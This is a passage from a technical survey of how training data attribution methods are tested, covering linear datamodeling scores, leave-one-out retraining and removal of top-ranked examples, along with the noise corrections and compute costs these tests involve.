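For example, if two models give a correlation of 0.30 and $c$ is 2, ten models should give 0.39, and no number of models will give more than 0.42. In tests, forecasts from two models came within 0.008 of the measured LDS of larger ensembles. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10, where single-model scores were so noisy that the forecast needed five models. A developer can therefore estimate from a few models whether a larger ensemble is worth training.

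Taking several checkpoints from each training run, or stopping training early, reduces the compute needed for the ensemble itself. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores on CIFAR-10 from 100 checkpoints, taken from different numbers of training runs. The LDS was 0.355 with 100 separate runs, 0.350 with ten and 0.329 with five. Stopping early lowered the LDS more. An ensemble of 100 models reached 0.308 after 25 passes through the data, 0.293 after 15 and 0.204 after five.

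In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the models need not be fully independent. One of their strategies makes many variants of a trained network by dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units. The other uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested both on digit and photograph classifiers and on a network that generates piano music, with TRAK, influence functions and gradient dot products. The strategies cut training time and storage by up to 80% and scoring time by up to 60%, while the LDS stayed similar. But variants of one network share its peculiarities, and averaging can't remove this shared noise, so a forecast calibrated on independently trained models would probably overstate the gain from averaging them.

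### Too few subsets

Using only $M$ subsets makes the measured LDS uncertain, as any small sample would. It also biases the Spearman correlation towards zero. The bias involves a second measure of rank agreement, Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. A subset's rank comes from comparing it with every other subset in the sample. In a small sample, a noticeable share of the terms in the Spearman formula compare a subset's prediction and its output with those of the same other subset, and these terms measure $\tau$ instead. On average, the sample value is

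$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho_M]=\frac{(M-2)\,\rho+3\tau}{M+1}.$$

For normally distributed pairs, $\tau$ is closer to zero than $\rho$. A Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.48 and a $\tau$ of 0.33. With $M$ subsets, the sample $\rho$ is on average too low by a fraction of about $1/(M+1)$, which is almost a fifth with four subsets but under 1% with 100. Bias therefore barely affects published scores based on 100 subsets, and the benefit of correcting for it is that experimenters can use fewer subsets.

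Solving the equation for $\rho$ gives an estimator with no bias, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding described in 1948:

$$\hat\rho^{\,\text{unb}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho_M-3\hat\tau_M}{M-2}.$$

In the earlier example with six subsets, Method A had a Spearman correlation of 0.71. Its predictions ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of subsets correctly and 3 incorrectly, so $\hat\tau$ is 0.6. If those six subsets were a random draw from a much larger collection, the unbiased estimate would be $(7\times0.714-3\times0.6)/4=0.80$.

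For a single query, the correction can make the estimate more variable, which may cancel the benefit. However, the LDS averages over many queries, which reduces the variability but not the bias, because every query's score errs in the same direction. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Vary and colleagues, bias was the larger part of the error. After correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 did without it, measured against the score from 300 subsets. Four subsets came within 3.2% of that score.

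Those four subsets still took 160 training runs, because the experiment averaged over 40 seeds for each. Another test with five seeds per subset, on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, showed similar gains for TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE. The threefold saving in subsets and the two- to fivefold saving in runs come from separate experiments, so one can't simply multiply them.

### When the corrections hold

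The noise correction assumes that the retraining seeds are independent of one another and of the seeds used for the attribution scores. The WikiText-2 experiment only partly met this assumption because it reused the same 20 seeds for every subset. A seed that raises the output by the same amount on all subsets doesn't change the correlation, and Vary and colleagues removed such shifts before estimating the noise. A seed may also affect some subsets more than others. The subsets are then no longer independent, and the proven error bounds don't strictly apply.

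The conversion from Pearson to Spearman also assumes that predictions and outputs jointly follow a normal distribution. As the experimenters averaged more seeds, departures from normality faded on CIFAR-10, but some persisted on QNLI, and they grew on WikiText-2. The practical effect was small, with the average discrepancy staying below 0.006.

For very noisy queries, a safeguard limits how much variance the correction can subtract, so some attenuation may remain. The correction does not apply to fixed-seed tests like MAGIC's, which have no training noise to remove.

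All the evidence comes from small models and from subsets containing half the data. The largest model was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,656 chunks of text. The derivations don't depend on model size, but the savings depend on $\lambda$. These three values of $\lambda$ differ by a factor of 18, so they are a poor guide to its value elsewhere.

### Reusing retrained models

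Vary and colleagues have released the outputs of all the models they retrained for the three tasks:

| Task and model | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Training runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

At the speeds implied by the TRAK paper, the QNLI runs alone would take about seven weeks on one A100. With these banks, a researcher can compute a new attribution method's LDS without retraining on subsets. They only need to train the models that the method itself uses and compare its predictions with the stored outputs. Because everyone uses the same retrained models, differences between methods can't come from differences in seeds, subsets or training recipes.

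A bank covers only the cases for which its makers recorded outputs. A new query, model output function, subset size or learning rate would require new measurements, and most of these changes would also require new training runs. If developers repeatedly tune their methods on a public bank, the methods may overfit to its subsets. Tuning on some of the subsets and testing on the rest would reduce this risk.

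### The cost at pretraining scale

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large text collection, is much more expensive to repeat. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the speed that the chips actually achieve and multiplying by the rental price. Assume that the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. Assume also the common rules of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) and that a model sees 20 tokens per parameter. An LDS test with 500 runs, each on half the data, would then cost:

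| Model size | One full training run | 500 half-data runs | 100 half-data runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | $270 | $67,000 | $13,000 |
| 10 billion | $27,000 | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 100 billion | $2.7 million | $670 million | $135 million |

The last column applies the largest saving that Vary and colleagues found, a factor of five. This saving would put a test on a billion-parameter model within reach of a university group, but it helps much less with the largest models. The figures are also on the low side, because developers usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

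The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. If a full run costs $200 million and a half-data run costs half that, 100 half-data runs would cost $10 billion, and even a minimal test with four subsets and two seeds would cost $800 million. For comparison, Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models.

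The cost of training frontier models is also rising by a factor of 3.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, a fivefold saving is cancelled in about 15 months. The LDS is therefore practical for small models and for fine-tuning, but researchers studying the pretraining of large models have to rely on cheaper measures that avoid full retraining.

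## Removing one training example and retraining

The most direct way to test attribution scores is to measure the leave-one-out effect of individual training examples, retraining the model without each one in turn. The leave-one-out correlation is the correlation between these effects and the examples' attribution scores, usually averaged over many queries.

Leave-one-out retraining is the oldest retraining test. It doesn't assume that the effects of different examples add up, because it removes only one example at a time. But it uses training runs inefficiently, since each leave-one-out model carries information about only one example, while a model trained on a random half of the data carries some information about every example. Experimenters therefore usually test only some of the examples individually, and how they choose them affects the result.

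### Early results on small models

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked a test image the model misclassified, then removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence in either direction, one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the measured ones. This was the favourable case, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum, as the influence-function formula assumes.

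Koh and Liang then tested influence functions on models that break the method's assumptions. A linear support vector machine uses a loss with a sharp corner, and the second derivative does not indicate how close a training example lies to that corner, so influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a smooth curve for the attribution calculation only, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 on the 100 most influential images. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, and the correlation was 0.86 on its 100 most influential images.

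The 0.86 correlation comes from an easy version of the test. Koh and Liang continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining the network from scratch. They also removed only images with extreme scores, which raises the correlation. For example, if scores and true effects correlated at 0.30 across a whole training set, with equally large errors everywhere, the correlation would be 0.69 among examples whose scores were three times as spread out as in the whole set, and 0.10 among examples whose scores were a third as spread out.

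### Failures in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the experiment on a similar small network and got similar results for the most influential images. For images at the 30th percentile of the influence scores, the correlation dropped sharply. They then moved to larger networks, removing the 40 most influential training images for the test image with the highest loss:

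| Network, roughly from shallow to deep | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

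Each figure comes from 40 removals and one test image, so chance could easily shift the lower ones by 0.15. The order of neighbouring rows means little, but the drop from the small network to ResNet-50 is too large to dismiss. Scores were mostly lower for a test image with a typical loss. With such an image, the Spearman correlation for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09.

These networks are too large for an exact inverse Hessian, so the approximation might have caused the poor results. To rule this out, Basu and colleagues trained tiny networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and computed the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Weight decay does not always help, however, since the VGG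 networks on CIFAR-10 scored higher without it.

The largest experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. For two randomly chosen test photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues also trained the original model for two more passes through the data without removing anything. The loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes this large can hide the effect of removing a single photograph, so the ImageNet result is at least as much evidence against the test as against influence functions.

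### What influence functions approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Three of them are differences in what the two procedures try to compute:

- Influence functions describe a move away from the trained weights, while full retraining starts from random ones. A network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good solutions, and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches.
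- In practice, the calculation includes damping, a constant added to the curvature so that the matrix has an inverse. Damping holds the parameters near their current values, and retraining has no such restraint.
- If the original training stopped early, further training also fits the remaining examples better. That improvement has nothing to do with the removed example.

The other two parts are approximation errors. One comes from extrapolating linearly from a tiny change in the example's weight to its full removal, and the other from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. In tasks ranging from regression to language modelling, the three differences in target accounted for most of the mismatch, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller.

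Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different standard of comparison, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the solution to a modified training problem. If $\theta^s$ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, the parameters "without" example $z$ are those that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2-\frac1N L(z;\theta).$$

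The last term pushes up the loss on $z$. The middle term, with damping $\gamma$, penalises any movement of the parameters. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from its output under $\theta^s$. For the usual classification loss, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. Without the last term, the minimum is at $\theta^s$, so additional training can't distort the comparison.

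Influence functions closely matched this quantity on the same kinds of networks where they failed to predict the results of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this idea as the classical response to the original formula's poor performance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify replacing the Hessian with a damped curvature matrix that always has an inverse.

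The new standard is useful for checking the calculation, such as whether a faster way of inverting the curvature loses accuracy. It is a weaker test of attribution because it relies on the same assumptions as the method being tested. It still doesn't show a company how its model would have turned out without a certain document. The importance of the starting point is also less settled than the 2022 analysis suggests, because Basu and colleagues had found similar correlations when retraining from scratch and from the trained weights.

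### One example against the noise of training

Even perfect attribution scores can have a leave-one-out correlation close to zero, because removing one example usually has a much smaller effect than changing the random seed. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated both the trained model and the attribution scores as random quantities. They found that noise from the initial weights and batch composition was often larger than the influence of a single example. Only rarely did a training example and a test example have a relationship that stayed consistent despite this noise. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

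Results for random halves give a rough estimate of how noisy single removals can be. If effects add up, the variance of a model's output across random halves of $n$ examples is about $n/4$ times the variance of the individual effects. The noise between seeds stays roughly the same, so the ratio of noise to signal is about $n/4$ times higher for single removals. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.43 for random halves, which implies about 43,000 for single photographs. By the attenuation formula, a perfect method would score 0.005 if the experimenter trained one model with a fresh seed for each removal. Reaching 0.9 would take about 180,000 seeds per photograph.

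Published leave-one-out scores on neural networks can be close to chance. For the dattri benchmark, Deng and colleagues used 5,000 MNIST training images to train 5,000 leave-one-out models of each of two kinds, logistic regression and a three-layer network with 110,000 parameters. On logistic regression, every attribution method beat chance, and influence functions were among the best. On the three-layer network, none of the methods worked well. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, later tested a new method on that network. The method simulates a change in an example's weight by running a few hundred further training steps. Its leave-one-out correlation was 0.022, which matched or exceeded the strongest earlier methods. For a single query with 5,000 removals, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.014 in either direction.

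On the same network and data, the method's LDS was 0.49. The two tests should nearly agree when effects are additive and training has no noise, but moderate noise is enough to explain the gap. If effects are additive and every retrained model has independent noise, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.7 on random halves would reduce the same underlying correlation of 0.64 to 0.49 in the LDS test and 0.022 in the leave-one-out test. Interactions between examples may also contribute. Either way, a leave-one-out correlation of 0.02 on a neural network is poor evidence that a method's scores are bad, and a difference of 0.01 between two methods is poor evidence that one is better.

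### Averaging over paired seeds

One remedy is to repeat every removal under many seeds and pair the runs by seed. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* with GPT-2 small and 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. They chose 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test was not limited to examples that a method ranked highly. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing one chosen sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs.

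Within each seed, all 51 runs had the same initial weights, data order and batches. When a sequence was missing, its batch shrank from eight sequences to seven and the later batches stayed as they were. If $\ell_q$ is the loss on query $q$, the measured effect of sequence $i$ is

$$\overline{\Delta\ell}_{q,i}=\frac1{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50}\Big[\ell_q\big(\theta^{(s)}_{-i}\big)-\ell_q\big(\theta^{(s)}_{\text{full}}\big)\Big].$$

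Subtracting within a seed cancels the seed's shared effect on both models, and averaging over 50 seeds reduces the remaining noise. Li and colleagues also averaged the attribution scores over the 50 models trained on all the data, then computed a Spearman correlation across the 50 removed sequences for each of 487 queries.

LoRIF's developers compared it with LoGRA, another influence-function method that stores compressed gradients. LoGRA stores each compressed gradient in full. LoRIF stores it as the product of two thin matrices, which saves space, so the gradients need less compression beforehand. The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). In a separate test on 232,585 blocks of WikiText-103, LoRIF also had the higher LDS, at 0.343 compared with 0.312 for LoGRA.

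The intervals reflect only the choice of queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 removed sequences and the same seeds, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some training noise may also remain after averaging, which would make the correlations understate the quality of both methods. One could estimate that noise from the 50 separate differences for each sequence, but the reported correlations are not corrected for it.

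This design averages over seeds, so it can show whether a method predicts the typical effect of leaving out a sequence, but not whether the method finds the sequences that mattered in one particular model.

### Replaying a single run

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out repeats a single training run exactly, with the same random seed, but without one example. The measured change is the effect of that example at the point in training where the model encountered it.

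In *dattri-LLM* (September 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues used this test on the language models GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained each model further on 512 sequences from WikiText-2, in one pass of 16 updates. They then replayed the run 50 times, each time without one randomly chosen sequence, and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out passages. Removing one sequence changes the loss so little that they used high-precision arithmetic and switched off every source of randomness they could, including dropout.

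The table gives the mean Spearman correlation per query. Dashes mark calculations that exceeded the memory or disk space of a machine with one Nvidia B200 chip:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 gradient entries per layer in each sample | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
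| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

AdamW-influence tracks an example's effect through the remaining updates and accounts for the internal state of AdamW, the optimiser used to train these models. A faster version averages the scores from ten random samples of gradient entries. On GPT-2, it took 28 seconds for all 64 queries instead of 19 minutes.

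AdamW-influence's lead over MAGIC is too small to mean much with one run and 50 removals. More surprisingly, MAGIC scores well below 1 even though it computes an exact derivative. Liu and colleagues trained with a standard optimiser setting instead of Ilyas and Engstrom's smoothed recipe, which may make the derivative less accurate for predicting the effect of a removal, though they did not test this.

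The three methods that track the training run most closely score highest on GPT-2, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE falls below TrackStar. The best scores on the larger models, 0.639 and 0.633, come from the version of AdamW-influence that samples gradient entries to reduce computation. Sampling lowered the correlation by 0.083 on GPT-2, and 8,192 entries are a smaller share of a larger layer. The lower scores therefore do not prove that removals are harder to predict in larger models.

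These correlations are about twice as high as those in the LoRIF study, but the targets differ. A score of 0.845 means the method largely ranks the 50 sequences correctly by their effect in this one run, including effects that depend on when each sequence appeared. Each model was trained with only one seed, so the same sequences may not matter in another run. The test also favours methods that extrapolate linearly, because the removed sequence has little time to change the course of training in sixteen small updates. Nobody has yet replayed a full pretraining run this way, which would take as much compute as the original run for each example removed.

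## Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

Removing a single training example usually changes a model's output less than changing the random seed does. To produce a larger effect, the top-removal test removes many examples at once, choosing those that an attribution method scores highest for a query, and then retrains the model. If the method has found the examples that matter, the retrained model should do much worse on that query. Many papers call this a brittleness test because it also shows how few training examples a prediction depends on.

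### The procedure

For a classifier, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a query that the model classifies correctly, such as the dog photograph.
2. Rank the training examples by their attribution scores for that query, starting with the most positive.
3. Remove the top $k$ examples and retrain the model from scratch with several seeds.
4. Average the margin over the seeds. If the average is below zero, count the prediction as flipped.
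5. Try other values of $k$ to find the smallest one that flips the prediction.
6. Repeat for more queries, and plot the share of predictions that flip against $k$.

If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked examples and $f$ is the margin, step 5 looks for

$$k_q=\min\big\{k:\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(z_q;\theta(D\setminus T_k,\xi))\big]<0\big\}.$$

Better methods have smaller values of $k_q$. For language models, experimenters usually measure how far the loss rises instead of waiting for a flip.

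Ilyas and colleagues define a prediction's data support as the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips the prediction. The test can only give an upper bound on its size. A flip proves that removing those $k$ examples is enough, but if the prediction doesn't flip, either no set of $k$ examples would flip it or the method failed to find one.

To find $k_q$, Ilyas and colleagues tried eight removal sizes, doubling from 10 to 1,280, and trained 20 models at each. They then fitted a decreasing curve to the average margins and found where it crossed zero. This estimate was noisy. Removing exactly that many images flipped only 67% of the predictions, while removing 20% more images flipped 92%, so they reported the larger number. A bisection search instead tries a size in the middle of the range, keeps the half that must contain the answer and repeats, so about eleven rounds can pick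 out one size from 1,280. Both methods assume that removing more examples never restores the correct prediction.

To evaluate SOURCE, Bae and colleagues tested six removal sizes in ascending order, with three seeds each, and stopped as soon as a prediction flipped. This saves training runs but makes it more likely that a prediction flips by chance. If noise alone flips a borderline prediction 5% of the time at each size, the probability of at least one flip in six independent tries is 26%. A control that removes random examples under the same stopping rule shows how many flips to expect without any attribution.

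Models retrained to test one method on one query are of little use for testing other methods or queries. With 100 queries, six sizes and three seeds, Bae and colleagues needed up to 1,800 training runs per method on each task. Ilyas and colleagues needed 48,000 runs to test datamodels on 300 queries, not counting the runs used to fit the datamodels. The 500 runs of a typical LDS test can be reused for thousands of queries and any number of methods.

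### How few images support a prediction

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues ranked the training images with datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks. Removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough to flip the prediction for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Rankings based on influence functions, TracIn or similarity of internal representations did much worse, and the best of them needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions. However, the influence functions were a weak version, restricted to the network's last layer.

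Similarity did much better a year later, in the experiments of Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. They trained one network on the CIFAR-10 images without using the labels, then ranked the training images in the query's class by how closely their representations resembled the query's. The ranking used no information about the classifier whose predictions it was meant to explain. On 100 test images, it compared well with methods that required many more trained models:

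| Ranking | Models trained to produce it | Flipped by removing fewer than 500 images | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

With only 100 queries, the gap between 23% and 16% could be chance, but the gap between 55% and 31% is too large to explain that way. Datamodels fitted to all 300,000 networks still beat similarity. On ImageNet, removing the examples ranked highest by similarity flipped 16 of 30 predictions with fewer than 130 removals each, far fewer than TRAK needed. TRAK used only four models there because their gradients already took up 160 gigabytes.

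The two studies reached different conclusions about similarity partly because they measured it differently. Ilyas and colleagues used representations from a network trained to predict the labels, and searched the whole training set. Singla and colleagues found that representations learned without labels worked better, as did searching only the query's class. They also replaced ordinary distance with a measure based on a linear classifier trained to separate the query from every training image in its class. This measure emphasises whatever is unusual about the query.

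CIFAR-10 may also favour similarity-based methods. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators test images beside the training images with the largest datamodel weights. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that one of these training images showed the same object or scene.

Removing the training images that similarity finds flips the prediction, so those images do affect it. But the similarity ranking, like BM25's, would be the same whichever classifier had been trained on this data. Singla and colleagues tested how much the choice of classifier matters by removing images that the methods had ranked for the original network, then training a different kind of network, MobileNetV2, on the rest. The similarity ranking now beat TRAK with 100 models and datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks also became less effective but still came first. Only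 some of the images that support a prediction therefore seem to matter for both kinds of network.

A related test mislabels the top-ranked images instead of removing them. Ilyas and colleagues found that 35 wrong labels were enough to flip half of the predictions. Singla and colleagues flipped 47% with fewer than 30 wrong labels, compared with 50% for the full datamodels and 20% for TRAK with 100 models. Mislabeling gives weaker evidence than removal that the images mattered in the original training run. Training on wrong labels for images that resemble the query can directly cause a wrong prediction, even if the model would have classified the query correctly without those images.

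### The class confound

A method can do fairly well on the top-removal test just by returning images with the same label as the query. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 1,280 dog images removes about a quarter of the class, while removing 1,280 images at random from the whole training set removes only about 128 dogs. A ranking that chose images at random from the query's class would therefore look better than random removal.

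Part of the effect comes from making the class rarer. In a well-calibrated classifier, reducing the number of dogs from 5,000 to 3,720 lowers the log-odds of "dog" against any other class by about $\ln(5000/3720)=0.30$. This could flip a prediction that favoured "dog" over "cat" by 57% to 43%, but not a confident one. The network also loses whatever it learned from the removed photographs about what dogs look like.

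A fair control removes random images from the query's own class, as both Ilyas and colleagues and Bae and colleagues did. In the study by Ilyas and colleagues, flipping a fifth of the predictions took more than 600 removals with this control, but fewer than 40 with datamodels. Those 40 images are less than 1% of the class, so removing images from the same class cannot by itself explain the datamodels' result.

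Some studies instead restrict every method to candidates from the query's class. For a query image of a dog, the test then measures how well a method identifies the dog images that matter most to the prediction. This removes an unfair advantage from methods that mostly return images of the right class, but it also gives label information to methods that otherwise ignore labels. Singla and colleagues found the restriction critical for their similarity ranking, whose top-ranked images flipped fewer predictions when removed if the candidates came from all ten classes. The restriction also excludes images from other classes that support the prediction, such as a photograph of a wolf that helps the network tell dogs from wild animals.

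Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, applied the restriction to every method they tested. Their own method replaces the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a degree of uncertainty. It then looks for the set of training examples whose absence would make the prediction for the query most uncertain. They compared several versions of this method with TRAK, EK-FAC and simpler rankings:

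| Data and network | Queries | Removed per query | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), small network | 100 | 50 to 300 | The new methods flipped clearly more predictions at every size |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 100 | 200 to 1,200 | The new methods led, but TRAK's results mostly overlapped with theirs |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?), BERT | 50 | 20 to 120 | EK-FAC tended to lead for small removals, and the best new methods caught up for large ones |

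The restriction probably helps the new methods more than it helps TRAK or EK-FAC. The new methods' score has no sign and does not depend on the training labels, so if they could choose from the whole training set, they might select a deer that looks like the dog. Removing that deer could make "dog" more likely. Limiting the candidates to dogs largely prevents this mistake. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may amplify their results.

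Two other choices favoured the new methods. Tailor and colleagues tuned the noise level of their Gaussian process on held-out queries by measuring how far the margin changed after removal, which is close to tuning on the test. They also ran TRAK on a single model, although it is designed to average over several. The comparison is fair for someone who has only one trained model, but it gives little evidence of how TRAK performs at its best.

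Tailor and colleagues also retrained from the same initial weights with the same data order, so a flip in their experiment might not recur with another seed. Bae and colleagues averaged over new seeds.

### Only the top of the ranking counts

At a given $k$, the test depends only on which examples are in the top $k$, whereas the LDS uses every score. The order of examples within the top $k$, or below it, makes no difference to the test. In the earlier example, the method that scored only the 50 important photographs correctly had the lower LDS, but it would do better on a top-removal test.

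The results for SOURCE show that the removal test and LDS can disagree. Bae and colleagues ran the removal test on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, RTE and a set of rotated digits, using 100 queries per task that the model classified correctly under all five seeds. SOURCE flipped the most predictions on all four, including CIFAR-10, where its ten-model average did not have the highest LDS. Its lead was larger on the rotated digits, where the network learned from two datasets one after the other and the other methods could not account for that order.

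Counting flips also ignores drops in the margin that don't change the prediction, such as one from 5 to 0.1. The average drop in the margin accounts for them. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels had by far the largest effect by this measure, followed by TracIn and then representation similarity.

The standard test never removes examples with negative scores, so a method could get every harmful example wrong and still come first. To test negative scores, an experimenter can remove the most negative examples and check whether the margin rises. Ilyas and colleagues included such removals in a broader experiment that compared predicted and measured changes in margin for many sets of CIFAR-10 images. Some sets had the most positive datamodel weights, some had the most negative, and others came from rival rankings. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, but the sets ranged from 10 to 1,280 images,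 and part of this agreement arises because larger removals tend to have larger effects. In a separate check, removing images with a weight of zero had almost no effect, as the datamodels predicted.

For language models, Quirke and colleagues report in *Bergson* that removing the top-scored 10% of training tokens raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. If the loss is the usual average per token, the typical probability of a correct token fell by about 6% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. The random control shows that the larger rise was not just due to having less data, but the top-scored tokens may simply have come from text on the same subjects as the evaluation passages. Removing the text that BM25 ranks highest would test this, just as same-class removal does for images.

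### Near-duplicates and the best set to remove

Perfect leave-one-out scores can fail the top-removal test when the training set contains near-duplicates. Suppose the dog photograph has a margin of 4, and the training set contains two copies of a picture that adds 5 to the margin whether one copy or both are present. Ten other pictures add 0.5 each. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so a method that estimated leave-one-out effects exactly would rank the ten other pictures first. Following that ranking, it would take nine removals to flip the prediction, although removing the two copies would be enough. A similarity ranking would probably put the copies at the top, which may be one reason such rankings do well on this test.

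Datamodels can detect the copies, because some random subsets contain neither of them. If each training example has a chance $\alpha$ of being in the subset and there are $m$ copies, the best additive weight for each copy is

$$5\,(1-\alpha)^{m-1}.$$

Each copy's weight is the effect of the picture multiplied by the chance that all the other copies are missing. With two copies and subsets that are random halves of the data, each weight is 2.5, so the copies rank first. With five copies, each weight falls to 0.31, below the 0.5 of the other pictures, so the datamodel ranks the copies too low. If the subsets contain only 10% of the data, the five copies each have a weight of 3.3 and rank first again.

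Ilyas and colleagues observed this pattern in real data. For one CIFAR-10 test image, datamodels fitted on 10% subsets identified a group of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted on 50% subsets missed. For other images, the 50% datamodels identified close matches that the 10% datamodels missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets reveal effects that depend on larger groups of examples. They estimated data support using only the 50% datamodels, so some predictions may depend on even fewer images than they estimated.

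Finding the best set to remove by direct search is not feasible, because there are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from 50,000 and testing each choice would require retraining. If the images' effects add up, the ten with the highest scores are the best set. If they don't, a common compromise is greedy selection, which chooses one image, updates the remaining scores to account for that choice, and repeats.

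Tailor and colleagues use greedy selection with two different objectives. Information loss measures how much more uncertain the prediction becomes when a set is missing from the full training data. Information gain measures how much the set reduces uncertainty when it is the only data available. The two objectives treat duplicates in opposite ways. Suppose that two identical pictures are the only evidence about a query, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The remaining variance is 1 with no pictures, 1/11 with one and 1/21 with both. The change in uncertainty is half the logarithm of the ratio between two variances:

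| | First picture chosen | Second picture chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{21}{11}=0.32$ | $\tfrac12\ln 11=1.20$ |
| Information gain | $\tfrac12\ln 11=1.20$ | $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{21}{11}=0.32$ |

When two training examples are duplicates, greedy selection by information loss tends to remove both, because the second becomes more valuable once the first is gone. Selection by information gain tends to skip the second because it adds little to the first, so a copy stays in the training set and still supports the prediction. Information loss therefore suits the removal test better in principle, but its greedy search may never start on a group of duplicates, because removing the first one appears to matter so little.

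Greedy selection is mathematically guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible information gain, but there is no such guarantee for information loss. The guarantee applies to uncertainty in the Gaussian process, not to flipped predictions in a retrained network.

On CIFAR-10, information gain flipped the most predictions for small and medium removals, and information loss did slightly better for the largest. TRAK, which adds up individual scores, came close to both, so accounting for redundancy seems to have made little difference there. The noise setting may be part of the reason, because when the noise is high, both objectives reduce to a sum of separate scores, so greedy selection picks the same examples as an ordinary ranking.

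## Cheaper substitutes for full retraining in language models

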